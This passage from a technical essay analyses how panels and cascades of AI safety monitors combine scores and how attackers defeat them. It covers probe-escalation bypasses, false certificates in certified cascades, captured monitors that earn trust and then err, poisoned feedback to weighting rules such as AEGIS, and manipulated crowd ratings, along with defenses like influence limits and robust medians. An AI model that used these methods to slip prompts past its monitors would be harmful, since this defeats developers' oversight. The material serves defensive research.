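If the n members are equally sensitive, this limit is no higher than a single member's when L(stacker) is at most 1/√n, or 0.58 for three members. Three equal weights that add up to 1 give exactly that threshold, and unequal weights with the same sum always give more. For example, weights of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 give 0.67. The stacker with the weight of 6 for the probe reaches 1.95, more than three times that threshold.

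Tholeti and Kalyani also show that for a weighted average, the limit is the average of the members' constants, weighted the same way. To minimize this limit, a developer would give all the weight to the least sensitive member, which may not be the most accurate one. Weights learned from accuracy don't account for the members' sensitivity.

The experiments used stacks of three small image classifiers. On handwritten digits, a stack that met the paper's condition kept 94.5% accuracy under a mild gradient attack, compared with 79.3% for a stack that broke it and 87.4% for the best single network. On CIFAR-10 photos, the figures were 13.8%, 12.7% and 12.5%, so meeting the condition hardly helped. The constant isn't a dependable measure of robustness either. The better stack on digits was more robust than the best single network, even though its measured local constant was higher (3.27 versus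 2.48).

A stacker's Lipschitz constant L is not enough to judge its robustness, partly because it ignores how far a prompt's score is from the threshold. If the score exceeds the threshold by m, no change to the stacker's inputs smaller than m/L can get the prompt through. Dividing all of the stacker's outputs and its threshold by ten makes L ten times smaller, but m shrinks by the same factor, so the attack is just as hard as before. Developers should therefore compare stackers by m/L on dangerous prompts.

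### Attacking the hand-over

An attacker can beat a cascade that starts with a probe by keeping the probe's score below the escalation threshold, so that the more capable classifier never runs. In the trial of Anthropic's cascade, the probe alone cleared about 94.5% of exchanges.

Suppose a probe can only escalate prompts to a classifier, not block them, and fails to escalate 5% of dangerous ones. If the classifier misses 10%, independently of the probe, the cascade misses 14.5%. Running both on every prompt and blocking if either flags it would miss only 0.5%. Developers can narrow this gap by lowering the escalation threshold, since the classifier will clear most of the extra false alarms. But an attacker still needs to evade only one of the two monitors, and can choose the easier one.

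A gate lets an attacker succeed without changing any monitor's score. In the earlier example, the same three scores led to a block when the gate treated the prompt as a chemistry question, but not when the gate treated it as program code. If an attacker can phrase the question as a comment in a program without affecting the scores, the prompt passes. An attacker with full control of the gate could lower the total to the lowest score on the panel, 0.40. Making the rule monotone in the scores doesn't prevent this, because the attack changes the weights.

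### Why certified members don't make a certified cascade

For some image classifiers, researchers can prove that no change to a particular image, up to a given size, will alter its label. Such a classifier returns a label and, where the proof succeeds, a certificate. A certifying cascade runs several such classifiers in order and returns the first certified label. If no label is certified, the cascade returns the last classifier's label.

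Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, prove that a cascade returning its first certified answer can issue a false certificate even when every member's certificates are correct. Suppose the first of two members labels an image of a cat "dog" but can't certify that label. The second certifies "cat", so the cascade returns a certified "cat". An attacker then changes the image slightly, within the certified limit, so that the first member can certify "dog". The cascade now returns "dog" without running the second member, which would still have labelled the image "cat". Neither member has broken a guarantee, because the first gave none for the original image.

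An attacker can look for an early member of the cascade that is wrong but uncertain, and make it certain. Alternatively, the attacker can remove the certificates of all the earlier members and make the last one give a wrong answer, which the cascade accepts without a certificate.

Mangal and colleagues attacked published cascades of two to seven networks. The table shows the share of test images each system labelled correctly in five of the fifteen set-ups.

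| Images and limit on the change | Best member, certified | Cascade, supposedly certified | Cascade, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 per pixel | 95.5% | 96.3% | 11.2% |
| Digits, 0.3 per pixel | 58.0% | 65.5% | 9.7% |
| Digits, total distance 1.58 | 44.0% | 74.5% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 per color value | 52.7% | 64.9% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per color value | 20.6% | 28.3% | 23.8% |

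In the first row, adding more members to a network with 95.5% certified accuracy produced a system that failed on almost nine images in ten. Mangal and colleagues write that a cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always below the certified accuracy of its best member, but this was true in only seven of their fifteen set-ups, all with digits. The cascade did somewhat better in the other eight, though a stronger attack might reverse that. The researchers mostly used a fast approximation of the certification procedure, and using the real procedure in one set-up lowered accuracy from 7.7% to 4.9%.

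A cascade of text safety monitors has the same flaw if it passes a prompt on only when a monitor's score is uncertain, even though such monitors rarely come with certificates. For example, a probe may give a dangerous prompt an uncertain score and pass it to a classifier that reliably flags every variant of it. If a small rewording makes the probe score the prompt as clearly harmless, the classifier never checks it.

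Mangal and colleagues propose a weighted vote whose certificates are correct. Certified members can't change their answers within the limit. In the worst case, all the uncertified members switch to the strongest rival answer. The panel's answer is therefore safe if

certified weight for the answer > all uncertified weight + certified weight for any rival

With weights of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the heaviest member outweighs the other two combined, 0.60 to 0.40. The guarantee is sound, but it holds exactly when that member has a certificate, whether or not the others do.

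This also happened in the experiments. Mangal and colleagues learned the weights from data, and for the published networks the heaviest member received at least 94.8% of the total weight. The vote then had the same certified accuracy as that member in nearly every set-up. Equal weights gave much lower certified accuracies, between 0.01% and 27%, because two networks seldom certified the same image. Each network had trained only on images that the previous ones couldn't certify.

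They also trained sets of three networks independently on all the images. With equal weights, the certified accuracy on digits was 95.56%, compared with 95.61% for the best member. The networks were so similar that they mostly failed on the same images. In principle, a vote can do better than its best member. If three members each certify half of the images, and their halves overlap so that three quarters of the images are each certified by two members, the vote certifies 75%.

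## Manipulating weights that are learned from feedback

If a panel keeps learning while in use, an attacker can manipulate its weights by influencing the feedback or by using a captured member that builds up a good record before doing harm.

### The multiplicative-weights rule

The classic method for learning weights this way is a rule from the 1990s called multiplicative weights, or Hedge. It works as follows:

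1. Every member starts with a weight of 1.
2. For each new case, the aggregator picks one member at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, and uses that member's answer.
3. When feedback arrives, every member receives a loss l, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Its weight then changes:

new weight = old weight × e^(−ηl)

The learning rate η sets the size of the penalty. If η is 0.05, each error reduces a member's weight by 4.9%. A member with 46 fewer errors than another has ten times the weight, no matter when the errors happened.

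The rule comes with a guarantee about regret, which is the expected number of errors the system makes minus the number made by its best member. For K members and T cases,

regret ≤ (ln K) / η + ηT / 8

With the best choice of η, the limit is √(T ln K / 2). For three members and a million cases, that is 741 errors, or fewer than one per thousand. The guarantee holds for any sequence of cases, including one chosen by an attacker, so the rule seems well suited to security.

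### AEGIS

Ghosh and colleagues' content-moderation system, AEGIS, combines three language models that they trained to recognize unsafe prompts and replies. After each judged example, AEGIS uses the formula above to update the weight it gives each model.

Running every model on every prompt is expensive, and human reviewers aren't always available, so the system alternates between two phases. In a short adaptation phase, all the models answer, and the system updates their weights using feedback. The model that does best then moderates alone for a much longer period, while a compliance team watches its performance. An attacker then has to get past only one monitor, which was chosen using feedback on a small number of cases.

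Ghosh and colleagues tested AEGIS on OpenAI's moderation dataset, with η at 0.05 and the language model GPT-4 supplying the feedback. The system's performance approached that of the best model. But they point out that if that model starts to perform poorly, the rule may keep favoring it and adapt only very slowly. A model that has made 100 fewer errors than another has 148 times its weight, and would have to fail on 100 prompts in a row, with the other right each time, before their weights were equal.

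Their remedy is a variant that adds a random disturbance to every weight at each update, so that the system can switch models more easily. They also expect it to help against attackers who can't tell which model is in charge. The formula in the paper is

new weight = old weight × e^(−ηl) + e^(−e^(−1/η))

However, the added term is a constant rather than a random value, and with the paper's setting of η = 0.26 it is 0.98 for every model and prompt. If a developer used the formula as printed, a model's average weight would settle at about 4.3 divided by its error rate, which is 43 for a model that errs on 10% of prompts and 21 for one that errs on 20%. If the better of these two models began to fail on every prompt, its weight would drop below the other's within four prompts. But in normal operation the system would pick the weaker model about a third of the time, and so err on roughly 13%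 of prompts instead of 10%.

Whoever supplies the feedback controls the weights. Ghosh and colleagues suggest getting it from a compliance team, an automated scoring model or a language-model judge, and warn that automated feedback may be wrong or may not follow the operator's safety policy. A judge that reads the same prompt as the monitors is also open to a shared-input attack. If a prompt misleads the judge, the monitors that classified it correctly lose weight and the ones that missed it don't. If one monitor missed 46 such prompts and another caught them all, the first monitor's weight relative to the second's would grow tenfold at η = 0.05.

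An attacker who can bias the feedback may not need a monitor that makes mistakes. Two of the three models in AEGIS are versions of Llama Guard that differ mainly in whether they count borderline content as unsafe. Labeling borderline prompts as safe in the feedback shifts weight to the permissive version. Biased ratings also did more damage than distorted scores from the judges in experiments by Sprejer and colleagues.

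### What the regret guarantee leaves open

Even with correct feedback, a panel with low regret can be unsafe, because regret is measured against the panel's best member. When dangers are rare and every error counts equally, the best member may be a monitor that never raises an alarm, just as a stacker may learn to ignore a specialized monitor. If 100 prompts in a million are dangerous, the silent monitor makes far fewer errors than one that catches them all but has a false positive rate of 1%. With η = 0.05, the silent monitor would have ten times the other's weight after about 4,700 prompts. To prevent this, a developer has to count a missed danger as at least 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

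The guarantee is also loose when few prompts are dangerous. If a missed danger counts as a loss of 1 and a false alarm as 0.01, the guarantee allows a three-member panel's total loss over a million prompts to exceed its best member's by up to 741. If 100 of those prompts are dangerous, the panel could miss all of them without violating the guarantee, even if its best member caught every one.

Finally, regret is a total over all cases, so it doesn't limit how many errors happen in a row. For example, a panel might consist of an honest monitor that is right 90% of the time and a monitor controlled by an attacker. The attacker's monitor answers 8,100 cases correctly, while the honest one makes about 810 errors. The attacker's monitor can then give wrong answers to about 900 cases before the two have made equally many errors, and the panel follows it on almost all of them. Over the 9,000 cases,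 the panel is wrong about 10% of the time, the same as the honest monitor alone, so its regret is close to zero. But an attacker who saves the dangerous prompts for the last 900 cases gets nearly all of them through.

### A member that plans its errors

Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2020) analyse this two-member panel in *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert*. They assume that the honest member is right with probability μ, independently each time, and that the malicious one always knows the right answer. The aggregator takes a weighted average of the two answers, and its loss is the distance between that average and the truth. This equals the chance of a wrong answer if the aggregator instead picks one member at random, with probability proportional to weight. Each error multiplies a member's weight by a fixed factor between 0 and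 1.

If the malicious member must fix its whole plan in advance, the average loss tends to 1 − μ, the honest member's own error rate, as the number of cases grows. In the long run, no such plan does better than answering wrongly every time. With equal starting weights and a penalty factor of one half, a member that always answers wrongly adds only about 1.26 errors in total, however long the system runs, because it quickly loses its weight. Etesami and colleagues conclude that the rule isn't very robust, since this simple attack does nearly as much harm as any other fixed plan. But given that limit on the average loss, a malicious member with a fixed plan hardly reduces the panel's long-run accuracy.

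A malicious member that adapts to what has happened so far can do more damage. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts Versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction*, proved that the worst average loss then lies strictly above 1 − μ and is at most 1 − μ². They obtained the lower limit by working out the effect of a simple strategy. If ρ is the malicious member's starting share of the weight, and g(ρ) its share after one error that the honest member doesn't make, the strategy produces an average loss of

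1 − μ + μ(1 − μ)(ρ − g(ρ))

With μ = 0.9, equal starting weights and a penalty factor of one half, ρ is 1/2 and g(ρ) is 1/3. The average loss is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1/6 = 0.015 higher than the honest member's 0.10, so the worst case is between 0.115 and 0.19.

The malicious member builds credibility by answering correctly and then uses it to give wrong answers. It answers wrongly when it has half of the weight, which usually reduces its share to a third. It then answers correctly until the honest member makes a mistake and the shares are equal again.

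| Malicious member's share of the weight | Its answer | Share of cases | Chance that the panel is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Wrong | 10% | 55% |
| 1/3 | Right | 90% | 6.7% |

Over time, the malicious and honest members are each right on 90% of cases, so a developer who compared their accuracies would see no difference. But the panel is right on only 88.5% of cases, because the malicious member makes its errors when it has the most influence.

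Etesami and colleagues also showed how to compute the best adaptive strategy for a given number of cases. In their simulations, its advantage over fixed plans grew with the number of cases. They then tested a panel of four honest members and one malicious one. When the honest members were equally accurate, the results were close to those for a two-member panel whose malicious member started with a fifth of the weight. The match was worse when the honest members' accuracies differed, as they would in most panels of monitors. The honest members in this comparison were right only half the time on average, so it is weak evidence about accurate panels.

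The assumption that the malicious member always knows the right answer is strong, but it is plausible for a captured monitor. The attacker knows which dangerous prompts are their own, and an accurate monitor can supply nearly correct answers for everything else.

### Smaller and shrinking penalties

A smaller penalty limits what a member can gain by timing its errors. At the η of 0.05 used in AEGIS, the same strategy raises the average loss only from 0.10 to 0.101, and by the regret formula no strategy can push it above about 0.106 in the long run. The drawback is the slow reaction that Ghosh and colleagues described, which lets a member with a long lead keep its influence after it begins to fail.

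Bayraktar and colleagues propose reducing η over time. For two members, they set it to

η = √(8 ln 2 / t)

where t is the number of the case. This is 2.35 for the first case, 0.24 for the hundredth and 0.024 for the ten-thousandth. The regret after 10,000 cases is then at most 118 errors, or 1.2%, and this percentage shrinks towards zero as the number of cases grows. The average loss returns to 1 − μ even against an adaptive attacker.

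The result depends on how the developer updates the weights. The regret theorem behind it applies if the aggregator recalculates every weight from the member's total number of errors, using the current η:

weight = e^(−η × total errors so far)

The paper instead prints an update that multiplies the old weight by the newest penalty. The two methods give the same weights if η is constant but not if it shrinks, because the printed update then permanently counts early errors for more than later ones. If a captured member answers 8,100 cases correctly, the honest member's errors in that period lower its weight so much that the captured member can then answer about 1,900 cases wrongly before the weights are equal, compared with 900 under the other method. Over 10,000 cases, the panel is wrong about 19% of the time. It makes 900 more errors than the honest member, far above the theorem's limit of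 118. Ghosh and colleagues mention a similar shrinking η as an option for AEGIS, so a developer who combined it with their update formula would have the same problem.

### When nobody knows the right answers

Many systems that combine human answers have no feedback at all. Like the detectors that gain weight by agreeing with one another, people in these systems count for more if they often agree with the rest. The standard method for crowdsourced labels is the Dawid-Skene model. It gives every worker two accuracies, one for items whose true label is "yes" and one for "no", and repeats two steps until the results stop changing:

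1. Estimate the probability of each label, using the workers' answers and their current accuracies. This is the log-odds vote with estimated accuracies.
2. Recalculate each worker's accuracies by comparing the worker's answers with these estimates.

A worker who always contradicts the majority soon gets a low estimated accuracy and loses influence. *Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that avoids this. The malicious workers agree with the others on items where they have little chance of changing the result, and use the reliability they gain to change the rest. They gain and use reliability on different items, whereas the malicious member in the two-member model did so at different times.

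Miao and colleagues added simulated malicious workers to three real datasets. In one of them, 64 people had judged whether 2,134 photos showed a genuine smile. When 27% of the workers were malicious, the attack changed nearly half of the final labels, whereas having those workers always contradict the majority changed very few. Two malicious workers who labelled 250 photos each were enough to change more than 10% of the labels. The model rated the malicious workers as highly reliable.

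The attack changed at most about 2% of the labels in another dataset, where people had judged whether tweets about companies were positive. Each tweet had 20 labels, compared with about eight for each photo, so an attacker had more honest answers to outweigh. A panel of monitors usually has even fewer answers per case than the photo dataset. The attacker was assumed to see all the honest workers' labels, but the attack still beat simpler attacks when the attacker saw the labels for only 30% of the items. The results count all changed labels, including a few that may have corrected mistakes.

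Truth discovery is a similar method for numbers. One version, called CRH, estimates each value as a weighted average and sets a worker's weight to

w = ln(total deviation of all workers / this worker's deviation)

where deviation is the sum of squared distances from the estimates. A worker responsible for 10% of the total deviation has a weight of 2.3, and one responsible for 1% has a weight of 4.6. As with log-odds weights, there is no upper limit.

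Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, attacked this method on texts that 38 people had rated for emotion, on a scale from −100 to 100. When 10% of the workers were malicious, the average squared error on the targeted texts was 93.69, which corresponds to a shift of about 10 points. The malicious workers stayed within the range of the honest ratings and gave up on texts whose results they had little chance of changing, and they received higher weights than the honest workers. In *Towards Data Poisoning Attacks in Crowd Sensing Systems*, the attacker likewise disguises malicious workers as normal ones while corrupting the results of truth discovery.

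Fang and colleagues also tested two defenses. One sorts the workers by their answers, splits them into four or five groups, and takes the median of the groups' weighted averages. The other removes the workers with the most influence on the results. Both reduced the damage. Removal worked better, but it requires knowing how many workers are malicious. In a small panel of monitors, it could easily remove an honest monitor whose influence comes from being the most accurate. The median defense became weaker as the number of attackers grew. With 30% malicious workers, it still left a squared error of 14.57 on temperature forecasts, which corresponds to an error of about four degrees.

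### Faking agreement between opponents

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses rating histories in a different way. Volunteers rate short notes that other users have attached to misleading posts. The system publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. It fits every rating with the formula

rating ≈ overall average + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's position × note's position)

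The positions mostly reflect political orientation. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for its high ratings. If both sides like it, the quality term rises, and the note can appear once that term exceeds 0.40.

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter et al., 2026) studied whether a group of accounts could fake this kind of agreement. A rater's position depends entirely on past ratings, so an attacker can make accounts look like political opponents and then have them all support the same note. In a simulation with X's public data, 100 accounts with 100 ratings each reached positions across most of the range of real users. Of the notes with below-median quality scores, the accounts could then lift 7.0% above the threshold with fewer than ten further ratings per note, or 10.7% if they could take up any position. The estimated cost was about $30 per note, nearly all of it for phone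 numbers to register the accounts.

They also found that rating a note "not helpful" can sometimes raise its quality score. With the raters held fixed, the system in effect fits a line to the ratings, plotted against rater position, and uses the line's height at position zero as the score. If all the existing raters are on the left and like the note, a bad rating from someone even further left tilts the line up towards the center, which raises the score. The score is therefore not monotone in the ratings. An attacker can exploit the same flaw in a stacker, getting past it by setting off an extra alarm.

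These figures apply only to the core formula. X has other safeguards, including checks for accounts that often vote together, and a published note attracts new ratings that may get it removed. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) used more than 15,000 simulated datasets and found that a coordinated group making up 5–20% of raters can also suppress chosen helpful notes while leaving most others unaffected.

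X has since added a defense that Selvam and colleagues developed. It recalculates a note's score using only ratings X requested from contributors, and holds the note back if this score differs too much from the original. If X asked a random 1% of users, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost to around $3,000 per note.

A developer could protect a panel of monitors in a similar way by learning the weights only from cases drawn at random from all traffic. An attacker would then have to submit many more prompts to influence the weights, because the system would ignore most of them when it updates.

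### Limiting influence to what a member has earned

The defenses described so far make it harder to gain undeserved weight. The Influence Limiter, which Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami designed in 2007 for systems that recommend books, films or websites, instead limits the damage that any member can do with the weight it has. Resnick and Sami (2008) explain in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* that research on regret usually adds the loss from trusting false information to the loss from ignoring good information. They first limit the damage from false information, then try to keep the loss of good information small.

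The algorithm takes the monitors' answers one at a time and records how each answer changes the prediction. Suppose a panel's estimate of danger is 0.60, and one more monitor's answer would raise it to 0.80. If the prompt is dangerous, the squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.04, and the monitor earns a credit of 0.12. If the prompt is harmless, the squared error rises from 0.36 to 0.64, and the monitor loses 0.28. Before applying the change, the algorithm shrinks it so that the possible loss is no larger than the monitor's credit plus a small starting allowance. A monitor with 0.05 available could raise the estimate only to 0.64.

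If the starting allowance is c/n, a member can never do more than c/n of harm beyond the good it has already done. An attacker with n fake identities can therefore cause at most c of net damage, however many honest members there are. Earning credit first doesn't raise this limit, because the attacker has to improve the predictions by as much as the later errors will worsen them. Repeating what earlier members have said earns no credit, since it leaves the prediction unchanged.

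The drawback is that the system partly ignores honest newcomers until they have proved themselves. Resnick and Sami showed that the information lost from each honest member grows at most with the logarithm of n/c. To see why this growth is slow, suppose every good answer increases a member's available credit by half. A member starting at 0.01 needs 12 good answers to reach 1, while one starting at 0.0001, which is a hundred times safer, needs 23.

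They also proved that every method with the same guarantee must lose about this much information in the worst case. This is because a well-informed newcomer and someone who guesses at random can look alike for a long time, so a safe system has to restrict both. Therefore, no useful system can withstand an unlimited number of fake identities. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol for a related problem, in which users decide whether to deal with one another. The worst-case loss per user grows more slowly than the average number of interactions and doesn't depend on the number of users.

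A panel of safety monitors should be an easier case than a public website, because the developer decides which monitors join and n is small. But the Influence Limiter, like Hedge, needs correct feedback. It also counts only the immediate effect of an answer, and Resnick and Sami warn that an attacker may be able to predict how a rating will affect later predictions. Credit gained on one kind of case can also be used to do harm on another. A captured monitor could gain credit by correctly lowering the estimates for thousands of harmless prompts that the other monitors rated as suspicious, then use it to wrongly lower the estimates for a few prompts about biological weapons. A developer could keep separate credit for each kind of danger, but where dangerous examples are rare, even an honest monitor would then take a long time to gain any influence.

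## Combining rules that tolerate faulty members

The Influence Limiter works only if someone eventually supplies the right answers. Other combining rules need no feedback and guarantee a sound result whatever the faulty members do, as long as there are few enough of them. The number of faulty members a rule can tolerate depends on whether the members report to a trusted aggregator or have to agree among themselves.

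### Generals and traitors

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, compared a computer system with faulty parts to an army with traitors among its generals. A commander sends each lieutenant an order to attack or retreat, and the lieutenants can exchange messages. Anyone may be a traitor, including the commander. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander gave.

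With three generals, one traitor makes this impossible. Suppose the commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 tells him the order was to retreat. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 has to attack. If the commander is the traitor and sent different orders, Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages, so he attacks in that case too. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who is ordered to retreat has to retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore always make two loyal lieutenants act differently by sending them different orders.

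The argument extends to larger groups. If six generals could cope with two traitors, then three could cope with one by each playing the parts of two generals. Three generals can't cope with one traitor, so six can't cope with two. In general, withstanding m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals.

Four generals, a commander and three lieutenants, can agree on an order despite one traitor. Each lieutenant forwards the commander's order to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions received. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal one still has two correct versions. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they hold the same three versions and reach the same decision. Lamport and colleagues show that the loyal generals can agree despite any number of traitors if orders carry signatures that nobody can forge.

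Most panels of safety monitors avoid this problem, because each monitor sends its output once, to a single aggregator, and so can't send different outputs to different recipients. The aggregator can then tolerate faulty monitors only if they make up less than half of the panel. Suppose three of six monitors raise an alarm. The prompt may be dangerous, with the attacker keeping the other three silent, or it may be harmless, with the attacker controlling the three that raised the alarm. The reports are identical, so any rule that uses only the reports gets one of these cases wrong. With five monitors, a majority vote can withstand two wrong outputs, whether they come from captured monitors or from mistakes by honest ones, so if two monitors are captured, the other three must all be correct.

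The one-third limit applies again if a developer runs copies of the aggregator on several machines so that no machine can decide alone. Without signatures, the developer needs at least four copies to withstand the capture of one.

### When the members have weights

In a weighted system, the limits apply to faulty members' share of the weight, not their number. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes a system in which language-model agents vote with weights based on their reputation, and an answer needs more than two thirds of the honest weight. In the five-monitor panel, monitor A had 41% of the weight, which is more than a third but less than half. If the monitors had to agree among themselves without signatures, capturing A alone could prevent agreement. A trusted aggregator with a suitable rule could still withstand that capture.

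One such rule is the weighted median. The aggregator sorts the scores from lowest to highest, adds up their weights in that order, and returns the score at which the total passes half. Suppose an attacker sets A's score to 0, while B, C, D and E give a dangerous prompt 0.90, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.70. A's weight doesn't reach half, but A and E together have 53%, so the weighted median is E's score of 0.70. The weighted average is 0.48. With a threshold of 0.5, the median blocks the prompt and the average lets it through.

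This protection disappears once a single monitor has more than half of the weight. If A were 99% accurate, it would have 52%, and the weighted median would equal A's score whatever the others reported. An attacker who captured A could then set the result to any value. With a weighted average, the other four monitors would still influence the result, with 48% of the weight.

Even below that limit, the weighted median is no safer than the weighted vote. Apart from ties, the median exceeds the blocking threshold exactly when monitors with more than half of the weight score above it, so the two rules block the same prompts. The earlier results for the weighted vote therefore also apply to the weighted median, including the drop in accuracy from 96.0% to 29.4% when an attacker captures A.

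### How far bad scores can move the result

Statisticians describe unreliable data with a contamination model, in which a score is the truth plus some ordinary error with probability 1 − α and can be anything with probability α. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) applies this model to panels of language-model judges and compares combining rules by their breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted members that can push the result arbitrarily far.

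Suppose five equally weighted monitors assign logits of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 to a dangerous prompt, and the panel blocks the prompt when the combined result is above zero. An attacker captures the monitors one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring one, and makes each report −20. The trimmed mean in the table drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the other three.

| Captured monitors | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
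|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| One | −2.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Two | −7.1 | −5.8 | 1.0 |
| Three | −11.5 | −13.0 | −20.0 |

The breakdown point is 1/5 for the mean, 2/5 for this trimmed mean and 3/5 for the median. In a large panel, the median's breakdown point approaches one half, which is the best possible for any rule whose output shifts by the same amount as the scores when they all shift equally. The trimmed mean can come close to this, but the developer has to choose how many scores to drop, so that corrupted scores don't stay in the average and honest ones aren't discarded needlessly.

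The geometric median extends the ordinary median to judges that each return several scores. Each judge's scores are treated as a point in space, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points. It has the same breakdown point as the ordinary median, and the two are identical when each judge returns only one score.

Acharya and colleagues show that adding judges can't repair the mean. If every judge has the same corruption rate, the mean's average error is

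bias = α × (average corrupted score − true score)

If judges that should rate a reply 3 return 0 in 10% of cases, the panel's average is biased downward by 0.3, however many judges it has. The bias can be arbitrarily large only if scores are unbounded. On a scale from 0 to 4, it can't exceed 4α, where α is the fraction of faulty scores.

The breakdown point can therefore make the mean look weaker than it is. If the five monitors in the table reported probabilities instead of logits, the lowest value a captured monitor could report would be 0. The mean would then be 0.67 with one captured monitor and 0.49 with two. With a threshold of 0.5, the panel would withstand one capture using the mean and two using the median.

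### When half of the sensors lie

In *Distributed Detection in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (2009), Marano, Matta and Tong showed that networks of sensors have a matching limit. When half of the sensors lie in a suitable way, the reports carry no information about the truth. Suppose each sensor observes correctly 80% of the time, and a random half of them always report the opposite of what they observe. If there is danger, the honest sensors raise an alarm 80% of the time and the lying ones 20%, so the average rate is 50%. If there is no danger, the two rates swap and the average is still 50%. Adding sensors in the same proportions doesn't help an aggregator that can't tell which ones are lying.

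Liars who always know the right answer, as in the malicious-expert model, can do this with fewer than half of the sensors. They stay silent when there is danger and raise an alarm when there is none. If L is their share and each honest sensor has accuracy p, the alarm rates are equal when

(1 − L)p = (1 − L)(1 − p) + L

L is 28.6% for 70% accuracy, 37.5% for 80% and 47.4% for 95%. The limit of one half is therefore reliable only if the honest members are nearly always right, and a panel of mediocre monitors can withstand fewer captured members than that limit implies.

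*A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines* (2015) found that an attacker who controls some of the sensors sometimes does better by making their reports as uninformative as possible than by always reversing them. If 70% of the sensors always reversed their answers and the aggregator's designer knew this, the designer could have the aggregator reverse the majority answer, but reversing reports that don't depend on the truth would recover no information.

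### Lies that look ordinary

Researchers developed several robust combining rules for federated learning, in which many devices train one shared model. Each device computes an update from its own data, and a server combines the updates. A rule called Krum selects an update that lies close to many others. Other rules take the median or the trimmed mean of each number across the updates. By Jo's formulas, a geometric median of seven members can withstand three faulty ones, Krum can withstand two, and Bulyan, a stricter rule, can withstand one.

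Attackers found that they could evade these defenses by keeping each false update within the normal spread of honest ones, so that no filter removed it, and letting the small errors add up over many rounds of training. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026), a study of language-model agents that share internal states instead of text, also notes that attackers can circumvent robust rules.

A panel of monitors makes a separate decision about each prompt, so small errors don't accumulate in the same way. But one small false score may be enough to change the decision on a borderline prompt. Suppose five monitors give logits of −0.5, −0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0. The median is 0.3, so the panel blocks the prompt. If an attacker captures the last monitor and makes it report −0.3, the median becomes −0.2 and the prompt passes. The false score lies between two genuine ones, so no test for outliers would catch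 it.

A few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided. Lamport and colleagues considered this harmless because neither plan is then clearly bad. With safety monitors, however, one of the two decisions is wrong, and an attacker can write a dangerous prompt that divides the honest monitors. A shared-input attack that fools only some of the panel and a single captured monitor can together defeat a median that would withstand either one alone.

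Rules that discard outliers can also discard the monitor that is right. *When Latent Agents Lie* points out that an honest specialist may be an outlier because it has information that the others lack. If only a monitor for biological weapons recognizes a dangerous prompt, a trimmed mean removes its score and a median gives it no more weight than any other. Letting such a monitor block prompts alone would avoid this, but an attacker who captured it could then block harmless prompts, as under the OR rule.

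### A geometric median for panels of judges

Panels of language-model judges usually average their scores, even though the judges' failures are often far from random. In the tests by Acharya and colleagues, a program read the scores from each judge's written answer and recorded zeros when it couldn't read them. This happened in 0.6% of cases on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, and for the smallest judge on a third of the multilingual prompts. A judge can also rate everything near the maximum or confuse one quality with another.

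Their method, RoPoLL, keeps the judges but replaces the average with the geometric median. With more than one score per judge, no simple formula gives the geometric median, so the program calculates it step by step:

1. Start from the ordinary average.
2. Measure the distance from this point to each judge's scores.
3. Calculate a new average in which each judge's weight is 1 divided by that distance.
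4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the point stops moving.

Suppose two judges rate a reply (3, 3) and (3, 4) for helpfulness and correctness, and a third returns (0, 0) because of an error. The estimate moves from the average, (2, 2.33), to (2.42, 2.72) after one round and (2.68, 2.96) after two, approaching the exact answer, (3, 3). The faulty judge's weight falls from a third to 19% in the first round and 11% in the second. The weights come from the scores for this one reply, so a judge can't build up influence with a good record, as it can under multiplicative weights.

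The method comes with a guarantee that holds wherever the corrupted judges put their scores. If at least a share 1 − α of the judges are within a distance r of the truth, the geometric median is within

r × (1 − α) / √(1 − 2α)

With one corrupted judge out of three, this is 1.15r. It rises to 1.34r with 40% corrupted and 3.6r with 49%, and has no upper limit at 50%. Adding judges doesn't reduce r, which depends on how accurate the honest judges are.

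To use this guarantee, a developer needs to know how likely enough judges are to be close to the truth. Acharya and colleagues derive this probability, but it is uninformative for panels of three, especially when the judges tend to make the same errors. The experiments are therefore better evidence for small panels.

The researchers used 13 judges with publicly available weights, ranging from 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, and three benchmarks of chatbot replies with reference ratings. Most tests used committees of three judges. For each reply, they corrupted each judge's score independently with a probability of up to 50%. They measured the root-mean-square error, a typical distance from the reference ratings that gives extra weight to large errors.

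The largest gap between averaging and the geometric median came from false scores far outside the rating scale. With 40% corruption on a benchmark whose ratings ran from 0 to 4, averaging had an error of about 4,951 and the geometric median had an error of about 9.2, which would still make the ratings useless. This test greatly exaggerates the geometric median's practical advantage, because a program could reject or cap any score outside the scale.

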